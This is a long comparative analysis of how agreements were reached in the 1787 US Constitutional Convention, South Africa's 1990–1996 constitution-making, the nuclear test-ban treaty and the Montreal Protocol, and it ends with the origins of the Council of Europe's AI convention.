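Madison defended the secrecy rule in June 1787, while the convention was still sitting. In his *Letter from James Madison to James Monroe*, he said that it would protect free discussion and prevent "a thousand erroneous and perhaps mischievous reports". He gave a fuller defence in 1830 to the historian Jared Sparks, who recorded it in his *Journal*. Madison said that opinions had been varied and crude at the start, and that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stay consistent.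 He thought that the convention would never have adopted a constitution if its debates had been public.

Madison attended the convention, and the vote of 16 July fits his account. But he was defending his own work 43 years later, and his account comes from another man's journal. In the same journal, he describes how Alexander Hamilton had misremembered the term of office he himself proposed for the president.

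Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, objected to the secrecy rule. In *To John Adams from Thomas Jefferson, 30 August 1787*, a letter mostly about French politics, he praised the French public for winning ground from the king through a change of opinion alone. He called the rule an "abominable" precedent, excusable only by the delegates' innocent intentions and "ignorance of the value of public discussions". Yet he called the delegates "an assembly of demigods" and expected their other decisions to be good and wise.

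Jefferson objected to the convention's secrecy rule as a precedent, while Madison defended it for its result. Both could be right, because a rule that helped these delegates agree might help worse ones hide what they were doing.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

Under Article VII of the new text, approval by conventions in nine states was enough to establish the constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same". This replaced the old requirement of approval by all thirteen state legislatures, which the constitution had no chance of meeting, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Ratification Clause*. Rhode Island had not even sent delegates to the convention.

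The lower ratification threshold made approval much more likely. If each state had an independent 90% chance of approving the text, as in the European example, all thirteen would approve it only about 25% of the time, but at least nine would do so more than 99% of the time.

The drafters had two reasons for having specially elected conventions approve the constitution, according to Rakove. State legislatures would lose power under the new text and might reject it. A legislature could also repeal what an earlier one had approved, whereas approval by the people's delegates would place the constitution above ordinary law. Massachusetts had set a precedent in 1780 by sending its state constitution to the towns for approval.

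States joined voluntarily, so Article VII worked much like the entry-into-force clause of a treaty. But the consequence of rejecting the constitution changed as states ratified. The first states to decide would have kept the Articles of Confederation if they had rejected it. After New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify, on 21 June 1788, a state that rejected it would stay outside the union its neighbours were forming.

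Nine ratifications were the legal minimum, but a union without Virginia, the most populous state, or New York, which separated New England from the other states, would have been weak. Opponents of the constitution had won about two thirds of the seats in New York's convention, but they lost their advantage when they learned that New Hampshire and Virginia had ratified. Some people in New York City also threatened to leave the state and join the union separately. Virginia's delegates felt less of this pressure because they voted on 25 June without knowing that New Hampshire had already become the ninth state to ratify.

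### Ratify now, amend later

Opponents in several states objected that the text had no bill of rights and gave Congress too much power, particularly over taxes. Mason and Randolph had wanted the state conventions to propose changes and a second national convention to consider them, but the other delegates refused. Supporters of the constitution, who called themselves Federalists, feared that amendments in one state would force the others to start again.

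In Massachusetts the Federalists probably began without a majority. John Hancock, the governor, proposed that the state ratify the Constitution unchanged and recommend nine amendments for the new Congress to consider. This let wavering delegates vote yes despite their objections. Four of the next five states to ratify, including Virginia and New York, also recommended amendments.

| State | Date | Vote | Switches needed to defeat it |
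|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187–168 | 10 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57–47 | 6 |
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 | 6 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 | 2 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 | 2 |

With margins this narrow, the recommendations may well have decided the result, but Hancock's popularity or the fear of being left out may also have done so. The promise bound nobody because a recommendation had no legal force. Some New York delegates wanted to reserve the right to withdraw if the amendments never came, but Madison advised Hamilton that this would not count as ratifying.

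Madison had thought a bill of rights unnecessary, but he promised voters in his district that he would support one, and he introduced it in Congress in 1789. The states ratified ten amendments by December 1791. These protected individual rights but mostly left out the limits on federal power that the state conventions had asked for. Even so, keeping the promise seems to have helped win over the last two states. North Carolina, which had declined to ratify in 1788, joined two months after Congress sent the amendments to the states. Rhode Island joined in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

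### Can others copy it?

The delegates in Philadelphia were able to agree partly because of who was absent. Nyberg stresses that enslaved people, women and Native Americans had no part in drafting or ratifying the text. The delegates protected the foreign slave trade until 1808 and required the return of people who escaped slavery. If North Carolina's vote did depend on the three-fifths bargain, the compromise was easier to reach because the people it harmed most were not there to object.

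The convention also included few political opponents. Rhode Island sent no delegates, and Patrick Henry, Virginia's best-known opponent of the constitution, had declined a seat. Two of New York's three delegates left on 10 July because they did not want the Articles replaced. Of the 55 men who attended at some point, 39 signed.

The delegates who remained shared a language, a legal tradition and the memory of a recent war fought on the same side, and most had served in Congress. They also agreed on what was wrong with the country. Elster notes that the economy was doing well in 1787, but that many people believed the country was badly governed and that state legislatures were ruining it by printing money and cancelling debts. He thinks the existence of these beliefs matters more than their truth in explaining why the delegates acted.

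The public could argue about the text for months afterwards, in newspapers, pamphlets and the elections for the state conventions, so the process had the wide end of Elster's hourglass. But the debate was much more open in some states than in others. In Pennsylvania, opponents stayed away from the legislature to prevent a vote on calling a convention, and a crowd dragged two of them back to make a quorum. The convention ratified by 46 to 23 on 12 December 1787, and the official record of its debates left out the speeches against ratification. A newspaper editor, Alexander Dallas, printed a fuller version. Rakove treats the seizure of the two legislators as a minor incident, while Nyberg sees it as typical of a rushed process. Connecticut debated for six days, while the conventions in Massachusetts, Virginia and New York each lasted more than three weeks and ended in close votes. The Federalists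 naturally moved fastest where they were strongest.

Rhode Island was the only state to hold a popular vote on the constitution. Voters rejected it in March 1788 by about eleven to one, but most Federalists boycotted the vote, so the margin is a poor measure of opinion there.

The public also could not see how the drafters had reached their conclusions. Richter (2012) writes on a US National Archives blog that, at the end of the convention, some delegates considered destroying the records because they feared their recorded disagreements would help opponents. Luther Martin of Maryland, who had left before the signing, published a hostile account during the ratification debate, according to Commonplace's *Madison's Gift*. Madison's own notes stayed private until after his death in 1836.

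Secrecy probably helped Gerry and Strong vote against the interests of their large state, but this can't be tested. The shared diagnosis, the missing opponents, the lower ratification threshold and some luck with absent delegates could also explain the convention's success. The Confederation Congress had many of the same members and, according to Sparks's journal, also met behind closed doors, yet it never got an amendment through all thirteen states.

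## South Africa's two-stage constitution, 1990–1996

The Philadelphia delegates could agree partly because many of their opponents stayed away, but in South Africa the parties that had to agree had been fighting each other for decades. The National Party had governed since 1948 under apartheid, a system that classified everyone by race and denied most people the vote. The African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, had taken up arms against it in 1961. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and freed Nelson Mandela, the movement's best-known prisoner. Six years later, an elected assembly adopted a constitution with the support of both parties and 86% of its members.

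### The argument over a percentage

The parties began formal talks in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). According to the Constitutional Court's judgment of 6 September 1996, nobody at the talks had won a free election, so nobody had the authority to write a constitution. The ANC and its allies concluded that only an elected assembly could do it. The government and other minority groups were willing to give up power but wanted to help write the rules for doing so.

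By May 1992 the two sides had moved closer. *Constitutional Reform*, part of the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database, records that the Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP), a mainly Zulu party, accepted an elected drafting body that month. The ANC accepted an interim constitution. The two sides still disagreed on the majority needed to adopt the new constitution. The National Party wanted 75% for the main issues, such as the powers of the regions, while the ANC proposed two thirds. According to South African History Online, the ANC then raised its offer to 70%, and 75% for the bill of rights, but the National Party refused.

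A five-point gap could end the talks because it affects how many seats a minority needs to block a text. The table applies the rival thresholds to the assembly elected in 1994, in which the ANC held 312 of the 490 seats.

| Adoption threshold | Votes needed | Seats needed to block | ANC's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 327 | 164 | 15 |
| 70% | 343 | 148 | 31 |
| 75% | 368 | 123 | 56 |

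In 1992 nobody knew how many seats each party would win. The National Party later won 99, too few to block anything alone, even at a 75% threshold. With the IFP's 48 seats, it would have been one short of a veto at 70%. The protection the party was holding out for would have been weaker than it probably expected.

The two sides also disagreed about how free the assembly should be. The government wanted the important parts of the constitution settled before the assembly existed, as We the People SA's *Finding Common Ground (1991-1993)* explains, while the ANC wanted an elected assembly with a fairly free hand. Brigitte Mabandla, a member of the ANC's constitutional committee, was glad the talks broke down because she thought the government was using them to entrench principles the ANC could not accept.

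The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa Reform Talks Stumble on Constitution* reported that the committee deadlock delayed the full convention for seven hours on 15 May. Mandela then approached de Klerk to stop the process from collapsing, but their meeting produced nothing concrete.

### Ramaphosa and Meyer

On 17 June 1992 attackers killed 43 people in the township of Boipatong. Mandela suspended talks with the government five days later, and the ANC presented fourteen demands for the government to meet before talks could resume. According to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to CODESA 1*, the return to talks began at the end of August, when the ANC decided to open a line of communication between its secretary-general, Cyril Ramaphosa, and Roelf Meyer, the government's minister for constitutional development.

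A private channel between two people let each side learn what the other could accept without first announcing a concession. On 26 September Mandela and de Klerk signed a Record of Understanding. They agreed that an elected assembly would write the constitution, bound only by principles agreed in advance, and that it would have a deadline and a way to break deadlocks. The ANC had accepted advance principles, which Mabandla had distrusted, and the government had accepted an elected assembly.

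The channel also alienated the IFP, whose leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, had taken no part in the agreement and denounced it. The party joined the 1994 election only a week before polling and walked out of the assembly in 1995. It was the only party in parliament that did not take part in the whole drafting process.

Talks among all the parties resumed in 1993, but the two largest parties kept settling the hardest questions between themselves. The two met in late October to finish the interim constitution and passed their agreements to the forum's technical committee. According to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to Multi party Negotiations*, the "six pack deal" that Mandela, de Klerk, Ramaphosa and Meyer made on 16 November provided for a five-year coalition government in which minority parties would have no veto in the cabinet. If the assembly could not reach a two-thirds majority,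 a 60% majority would decide.

### An interim constitution, then a final one

The old parliament enacted the interim constitution, which took effect on 27 April 1994, the day of the first election open to all races. The two houses of the new parliament then sat together as the Constitutional Assembly. The interim constitution gave them two years to adopt a final text by a two-thirds majority of all members. The text had to comply with 34 Constitutional Principles, but the interim constitution set no other limits on what they could write.

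The principles protected people who expected to lose the election, in different ways for different groups:

- Small parties got a guarantee of multi-party democracy and, in general, proportional representation, so they could expect to keep seats in future parliaments.
- Parties with a regional base, such as the IFP in KwaZulu-Natal, got a promise that the provinces' powers would not be substantially less than under the interim constitution.
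- Afrikaans speakers and other language groups got protection for the diversity of language and culture.
- Everyone got enforceable basic rights, which an ordinary majority in parliament could not remove.

These promises would have meant little if the ANC could decide for itself whether it had kept them, so the final text had no legal force until a new Constitutional Court certified that every provision complied. Chile tried a similar arrangement in 2023, with twelve principles and a panel of lawyers, but one side there could reach the adoption threshold without the other. In South Africa, the ANC was 15 votes short of the threshold. Absent members counted against the text and the IFP was boycotting, so the ANC had to find those votes among the other parties.

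The interim constitution guaranteed the National Party a share of government, so the party could have gained from delay if a deadlock in the assembly had left that constitution in force. A tie-breaker protected the majority against this. A text with only an ordinary majority would go to a panel of experts and, if that failed, to a referendum, where it needed 60% of the vote. The ANC had won 62.6% in 1994, so it had a fair chance of winning a referendum alone but could not be confident of it. Both sides therefore had reason to settle, and the assembly never used the tie-breaker.

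### The court sends the text back

The assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996, and the Constitutional Court heard nine days of argument on it in July. Five political parties and 84 other people and organisations lodged objections, which ran to about 2,500 pages. The court rejected many of them as irrelevant, including complaints that the assembly had ignored submissions or worked without transparency. It had no power to judge whether the assembly's political choices were wise. It also read the principles generously. Where a provision had two possible meanings, the judges adopted the one that complied with the principles and told later courts to keep to that meaning unless there were very strong reasons not to.

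Even so, they found nine failures and refused to certify the text. Two of these show how the review worked.

One defect was that the principles required special procedures as well as special majorities for amendments, and the judges found that the text did not require special procedures. This mattered because once the court had certified a text, no one could challenge its compliance with the principles in court again, so only the amendment rule would stop a later parliament from undoing them.

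The judges also objected to the reduction in the provinces' powers. They compared the provincial powers in the new text with those in the interim constitution, both individually and as a whole. The provinces had lost some control over the police, local government, post-school education and traditional leaders. The judges would have accepted those losses alone, but the text also made it easier for national laws to override provincial ones, and they decided that the combined loss was substantial. They admitted that this judgment was partly subjective and that the assembly might have been better placed to make it. The IFP, one of the objectors, had boycotted the drafting but still benefited from a promise to protect provincial powers, which parliament had added to the principles shortly before the 1994 election.

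The judges still called the text a "monumental achievement" and expected its faults to be easy to correct. The assembly approved a revised text in October. The Constitutional Court held a hearing on 18–20 November and approved the text on 4 December (*Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*, 1996). Mandela signed it six days later, and it took effect in February 1997.

The Heritage Portal, a South African history website, points out how odd this arrangement was. The elected assembly was the high point of the new democracy, yet unelected judges could reject its work by applying principles that unelected negotiators had written. The Constitutional Court accepted part of this criticism, saying that the interim constitution had no claim to lasting legitimacy because the negotiators who wrote it had no mandate from voters. The arrangement can be defended because the parties had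 accepted the principles before the election, and the National Party would probably not have agreed to an elected assembly without them. The judges also used their power narrowly, approving the great majority of the provisions and leaving the assembly to decide how to repair the rest.

### Two million submissions

In a January 1995 speech, Ramaphosa, who chaired the assembly, said that the drafting "must not be the preserve of the 490 members" (quoted in Barnes and De Klerk, *South Africa's multi-party constitutional negotiation process*). People could write in, phone a talk line, use the internet or speak at a public meeting. The assembly also worked with local organisations to send staff to remote areas and to places where few people could read. The ANC's Mohammed Valli Moosa had warned that an ordinary call for submissions would bring many from the privileged and few from anyone else.

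In April 1996 Ramaphosa said that more than two million people had taken part. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, reports nearly 1.7 million submissions, and about 95,000 people at more than a thousand workshops and meetings. Most of the submissions were signatures on petitions. Hudson (2015), in *The Impact of Public Participation*, puts the number that contained arguments about the text at 15,292, less than 1% of the total.

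Staff collated the submissions into reports that noted where people agreed, and the assembly's committees worked from these. The members were unsure what to do with the submissions. Tony Leon, leader of the small Democratic Party, told his committee in 1994 that it would be "festooned with paper". He asked how much weight to give the people who wrote in, when the members represented all the people who had not.

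Hudson, who had traced the public's influence on Iceland's draft, also searched the South African records. In *Does Popular Participation in Constitution-Making Matter?* (2020), he concluded that letters, petitions and meetings had little effect on the constitution, and quoted assembly members' explanations. An opposition member told him that the assembly took organised groups such as chambers of commerce far more seriously than a comment from "random Mr. X", and thought the real purpose of the programme was to make people accept the result. An ANC member said that the quality of an argument counted for more than the number of people behind it, so one person might persuade a committee when thousands could not.

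Hudson, in *The Veil of Participation*, attributes the small effect of public submissions to strong parties. A disciplined party with a programme already knows what it wants, so it has less use for outside suggestions. This explanation fits South Africa well, though his finding there is harder to check than his finding for Iceland. In his 2015 slides, he called matching submissions to constitutional content his biggest research problem. The reports may also have passed on ideas that no one can now trace to a letter. But the members he interviewed did not exaggerate how much they had listened, though they had good reason to.

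The programme may have increased acceptance of the constitution more than it shaped its content. In a survey commissioned by the assembly, 48% of South Africans said they felt part of the process, and later surveys found fairly high support for the constitution. The programme probably contributed to that support, but so did the end of apartheid and Mandela's popularity, and nobody can separate their effects.

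### Public drafts, private bargains

The assembly held public sessions, consulted experts and published successive drafts, so anyone could follow most of the text as it developed. By the spring of 1996 the three hardest disputes were left: whether employers could lock out striking workers, how far the constitution would protect property against land reform, and whether the state would have to support schools that taught in a single language, which many Afrikaans speakers wanted. But ANC and National Party negotiators worked on these in private, including at a retreat in Arniston in April, and reached the last agreements shortly before the vote.

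This was close to Elster's advice. Public debate came before and during the drafting, while the bargaining took place where negotiators could trade one issue for another. As a result, people who had sent in submissions on schools or property could not see why the final wording was chosen.

The court also rejected some terms the parties had agreed in private. The drafters had omitted employers' right to lock out workers from the constitution and had protected the Labour Relations Act of 1995 from constitutional challenge. The trade unions had held a national strike over the lockout question a week before the vote. The judges accepted the omission but rejected the protection for the Act, because an ordinary law could not be exempt from the constitution. They also required the text to recognise individual employers' right to bargain. The review therefore stopped the two largest parties from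 rewriting the 1993 bargain to suit themselves.

The parties did not keep every part of that bargain. The final constitution did not require a coalition government, and de Klerk announced that the National Party was leaving the existing one the day after the assembly voted.

### Who paid for the compromise?

Critics on the left argue that the settlement gave the black majority political power but left most land and wealth with the white minority. The interim constitution protected existing property rights, and one of the principles required an independent central bank, so unelected negotiators settled part of economic policy before the first democratic election. The final text allows the state to expropriate land for reform but requires compensation. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend it so that compensation could be nil. The amendment won 204 votes in the National Assembly but needed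 267. Some opponents thought it went too far, and others thought it did not go far enough.

Whether the compromise caused the slow pace of land reform is less clear. A panel led by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe reported in 2017 that corruption, weak administration and a lack of political will had held land reform back more than the duty to pay compensation. The constitution also contains rights to housing, health care and education, which many older constitutions lack. The critics have a stronger case about the process, since the people who stood to gain most from redistribution were not present when the two parties settled these questions.

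### What others could not easily copy

Ramaphosa and Meyer could make a deal because their parties would honour it. De Klerk had also tested his authority in March 1992, when 69% of white voters backed continued negotiations in a referendum. Private channels are much less useful to people like Chile's independents, whose promises bound only themselves. Even in South Africa, the private channel worked only for the parties inside it, and the IFP, which was outside it, left the negotiations.

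Both sides also feared what would happen if the talks failed. About 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and 1994, and the Constitutional Court wrote that most South Africans had realised the country needed rescuing "from imminent disaster". But this fear did not make agreement inevitable. *Accounting for South Africa's successful transition to Democracy*, a discussion paper published by the London School of Economics, argues that a stalemate depends on how leaders judge the alternatives to talking. In the mid-1980s President P. W. Botha also faced an uprising, but he believed that a mixture of reform and repression would preserve minority rule. De Klerk, who replaced him in 1989, chose to negotiate.

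The two sides also needed each other in a way that states rarely do. The National Party could not leave the country after giving up power, and the ANC could not govern without the army, the civil service and the economy, which were still in white hands. Principles agreed in advance reassured a minority that would be bound by the final constitution even if it objected. A government negotiating a treaty has a simpler protection, because it can decline to ratify. Such principles might still persuade a powerful state to start negotiating, but no court's certification could bind that state to a treaty it refused.

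## Two treaties compared: nuclear tests and the ozone layer

No majority can force a state to join a treaty, so negotiators have to decide how many refusals the others can tolerate, and they set that limit in the treaty's rule on entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed eleven ratifications covering two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It took effect a little over fifteen months later, and every country has since joined.

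### Why the test ban names 44 states

The test ban forbids all nuclear explosions, however small. Governments negotiated it from January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that decides by consensus. The participants included the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), as well as India and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes but had refused to join that treaty. Israel, in the same position, became a full member of the conference in June 1996.

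*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, describes the options for when the treaty would take effect. Australia wanted to require any 60 ratifications, and Japan any 30. Sweden suggested 40, including the five nuclear powers. The United States suggested a conference that could waive the requirements after two years if all five had ratified. China, Russia and Britain insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan must ratify too. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a certain number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the states that mattered would join. Pakistan wanted to bind India, and several Arab governments wanted to bind Israel.

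India and Israel objected to being singled out in a list of only those eight states, and other governments feared that such a list would seem to recognise three more nuclear powers. The negotiators therefore looked for a neutral formula that would include all eight. According to *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, part of an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, a state is listed if it belonged to the conference on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. The conference had admitted Israel the day before the cut-off date. The formula produced a list of 44 states, including Bangladesh, Finland and Peru, and gave each one a veto.

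India had already said that it would not join without a timetable for abolishing nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that "India cannot accept any restraints on its capability" while other countries kept their weapons. She later said that the governments insisting on listing India did not want the treaty to enter into force. An earlier draft had listed the states that would host certain monitoring stations, and India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network, so the attempt to bind India reduced the cooperation it was already giving.

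In August 1996 India blocked consensus in Geneva on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Moving to the General Assembly meant India could no longer block adoption, but under the treaty's terms it still could not enter into force unless India ratified it.

Johnson blames neglect and a self-imposed deadline. Negotiators had assumed that the entry rule would fall into place at the end, as it had for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed any 65 ratifications. Britain's government told Weston to be more flexible only in late June, which was too late. Johnson also doubts that China, Russia or Britain would have rejected the treaty over a looser rule. For Russia, she relies on one former American official's recollection of a memo in which Moscow offered to conclude the ban among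 the five nuclear powers and then open it to others. She has less evidence for China. But if the memo existed, India received its veto partly to satisfy a demand that Russia was prepared to drop.

Britain backed a strict rule because it expected the rule to reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Pakistan voted for the text but has never signed it.

### Thirty years without entry into force

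In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a notice from the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Thirty-five of the 44 named states have ratified. The other nine are:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified.
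- Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval required 67 votes in favor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, has noted that some of the other states whose ratification is missing tie their decision to that of the United States. Russia said it withdrew its ratification to match the American position. It remains a signatory, and its officials blame the United States for the deadlock, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

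Signatories hold a conference about every two years to urge the remaining states to ratify. FAS's *Article XIV* stresses that these conferences cannot waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify, so they can only apply political pressure.

Much of the treaty operates anyway. Its organisation runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The network was 90% complete by 2019 (Carlson, 2019). In October 2006, when it was about 60% complete, more than 20 stations detected the tremor from North Korea's first nuclear test, and signatories had a preliminary analysis within two hours. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada, about 7,000 kilometres away, detected a radioactive gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. The explosion's yield was below one kiloton, smaller than the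 network's designers had promised to detect. The treaty's inspectors could not visit the site, however, because on-site inspections begin only when the treaty enters into force.

Governments have also mostly stopped testing. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, from 2006 to 2017, are known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) attributes this to a moratorium that the other powers had observed since the early 1990s, though France broke its own in 1995 and tested until January 1996. The treaty cannot have caused the American, British and Russian halts, which came before the negotiations. China's halt is more closely linked to the treaty, since China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, as the talks were ending, and announced a moratorium from the next day.

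The habit of not testing is under strain. In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) could not establish whether he meant explosions or tests of missiles. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). A state could try to hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The United States has run an experiment to learn how to detect such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). On-site inspections are meant to settle such accusations, but they can't begin until the treaty enters into force, which the entry rule has prevented. The monitoring network also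 has money problems (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

A looser rule might not have solved this. Sweden's version and the American one both required ratification by all five nuclear powers, and three of those ratifications are still missing. Only a simple number of ratifications, like Australia's 60, would have brought the treaty into force, and it would mostly have bound states that had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors still could not have entered North Korea or China without permission.

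Johnson replies that a treaty in force attracts latecomers. The Clinton administration got the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Senate in April 1997, days before it took effect, partly by arguing that a country outside it would lose posts and influence in the organisation that implements it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France and China, and both joined in 1992. These are good precedents, but the test ban fell 19 votes short in the Senate, and the prospect of seats on a committee in Vienna seems unlikely to have changed that many votes.

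### The ozone layer: a framework, then limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework convention that set no limit on any chemical. Article 2 requires the parties (the states that have ratified it) to take "appropriate measures" under the convention and any protocols they have joined (Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025).

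Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments already had a forum and an agreed aim, and on 16 September 1987 they adopted the limits in Montreal. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Parties had to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998.

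Under Article 16, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified by then. These conditions prevented one or two large consumers, or a group of small ones, from starting alone. A state could block the protocol by itself only if it consumed more than a third of the total. By the deadline, 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified. Sixteen of the states had done so before mid-December, already more than the eleven required, so the consumption condition was probably harder to meet. The Community and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December.

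The drafters also penalized countries that stayed out. Each party had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year. A party's consumption normally meant its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A party that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would have to count all 100 against its consumption limit. The parties also planned to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals. A non-party could escape the import bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits, so the bans penalized exceeding those limits more than failing to join.

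Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they had done little to cause the damage and wanted refrigerators. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the cuts by ten years. The 1987 text promised them help with new technology but did not create a fund, and China and India stayed out. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, paid for by richer countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This suggests that the money mattered, though the trade rules were also about to tighten. In November 2026 the parties agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund for 2027–2029, including 335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves both ozone treaties.

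Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals already covered without a new treaty. If they try and fail to reach consensus, the 1987 text allows a decision by two thirds of the parties voting, provided they represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive notice. A state consents to this procedure when it ratifies, and can avoid later decisions only by withdrawing. In London in 1990, the parties used the procedure to replace the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

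Adding new chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have adopted five. The latest, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments have phased out 99.5% of the substances that deplete ozone.

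### A worked example

Suppose six states carry out all of a dangerous activity. A has 35% of it, B has 25%, C has 15%, D and E have 10% each, and F has 5%. A treaty requires each party to halve its activity. Outsiders can take over the abandoned business, but each can expand its own activity by at most 40%. B refuses to join under any rule. D, E and F are willing to start at once. A and C will join only if the parties account for at least two thirds of the activity, because they fear being undercut.

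| Entry rule | Who is bound | Cut by parties | Taken over by outsiders | Fall in total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three states | D, E, F | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | None |
| Four states with two thirds of the activity | A, C, D, E, F | 37.5 points | 10 points | 27.5 points |
| All six states | Nobody | None | None | None |

With the lowest threshold for entry into force, the treaty starts quickly but achieves nothing at first. Its first parties, D, E and F, have 25% between them. If A joined alone, the parties' share would rise to 60%, and if C joined alone it would rise to 40%, so each waits for the other. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a low threshold of this kind, requiring only five ratifications. The highest threshold protects everyone from being undercut, since nobody has to act until everybody does, but it allows B's refusal to stop the other five.

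The middle rule lets A and C ratify safely, because neither is bound until the treaty covers enough of the activity. A still has a veto, because the others account for only 65% of the activity. A trade ban could help further. If B's extra ten points all come from sales to the parties, an import ban removes them and the total falls by 37.5 points. B would also lose its existing customers in those countries, which gives it a reason to reconsider.

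No percentage rule based on past testing would have identified India as essential to the test ban. India had carried out one test before 1998, a tiny fraction of the world's total, but Pakistan would not commit itself without India. When states fear a rival's weapons, the rival's share of past tests matters little to them.

### Was ozone an easy case?

Critics of the ozone analogy point out that a few chemical companies made most CFCs, that substitutes existed, and that governments could count what factories produced and shipped, all of which helped. A share-based entry rule needs a quantity that states can estimate and accept, which is harder to find for AI than for CFCs.

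The objection about substitutes is weaker than it looks, because for many uses none was ready for sale in 1987, and fixed limits gave companies a reason to develop them. Compliance is also sometimes hard to measure. Scientists observe more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the protocol now controls, in the atmosphere than governments' reports can explain. In response, the parties at their November 2026 meeting encouraged states to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

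The test ban did not succeed, even though only eight or nine states had serious nuclear programmes and the monitoring network detected an explosion below one kiloton while it was still incomplete. The two treaties differed in what a reluctant state would lose by joining. Under the ozone treaty, China and India could still have the refrigerators they wanted, and other countries could pay part of the cost of making them without ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1996 India's nuclear establishment wanted to test a weapon. No fund was likely to persuade it to give that up, and a trade ban would not have helped because nuclear tests are not traded.

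## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

Governments made the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on AI, easier for reluctant states to join than the test ban. They let each party decide how to deal with its own companies, and they exempted national security. Twenty states and the European Union have signed the convention since September 2024. Only two of the 21 have ratified it, and it is not in force.

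The Council of Europe, which produced the treaty, has 46 member states and is based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Council and from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to it.

### A mandate for general principles

In May 2019 the Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, asked for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September it set up a temporary committee to carry out the study and consult widely. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, follows the process through the documents the Council has released.

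The study, published in December 2020, compared a framework convention with an ordinary one, which would set concrete obligations and give rights to people and organisations. A framework convention would leave governments more freedom, and the study gave three arguments for it: detailed rules for AI might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid regulation could hold back innovation. The committee also recommended a text that states outside Europe could easily join.

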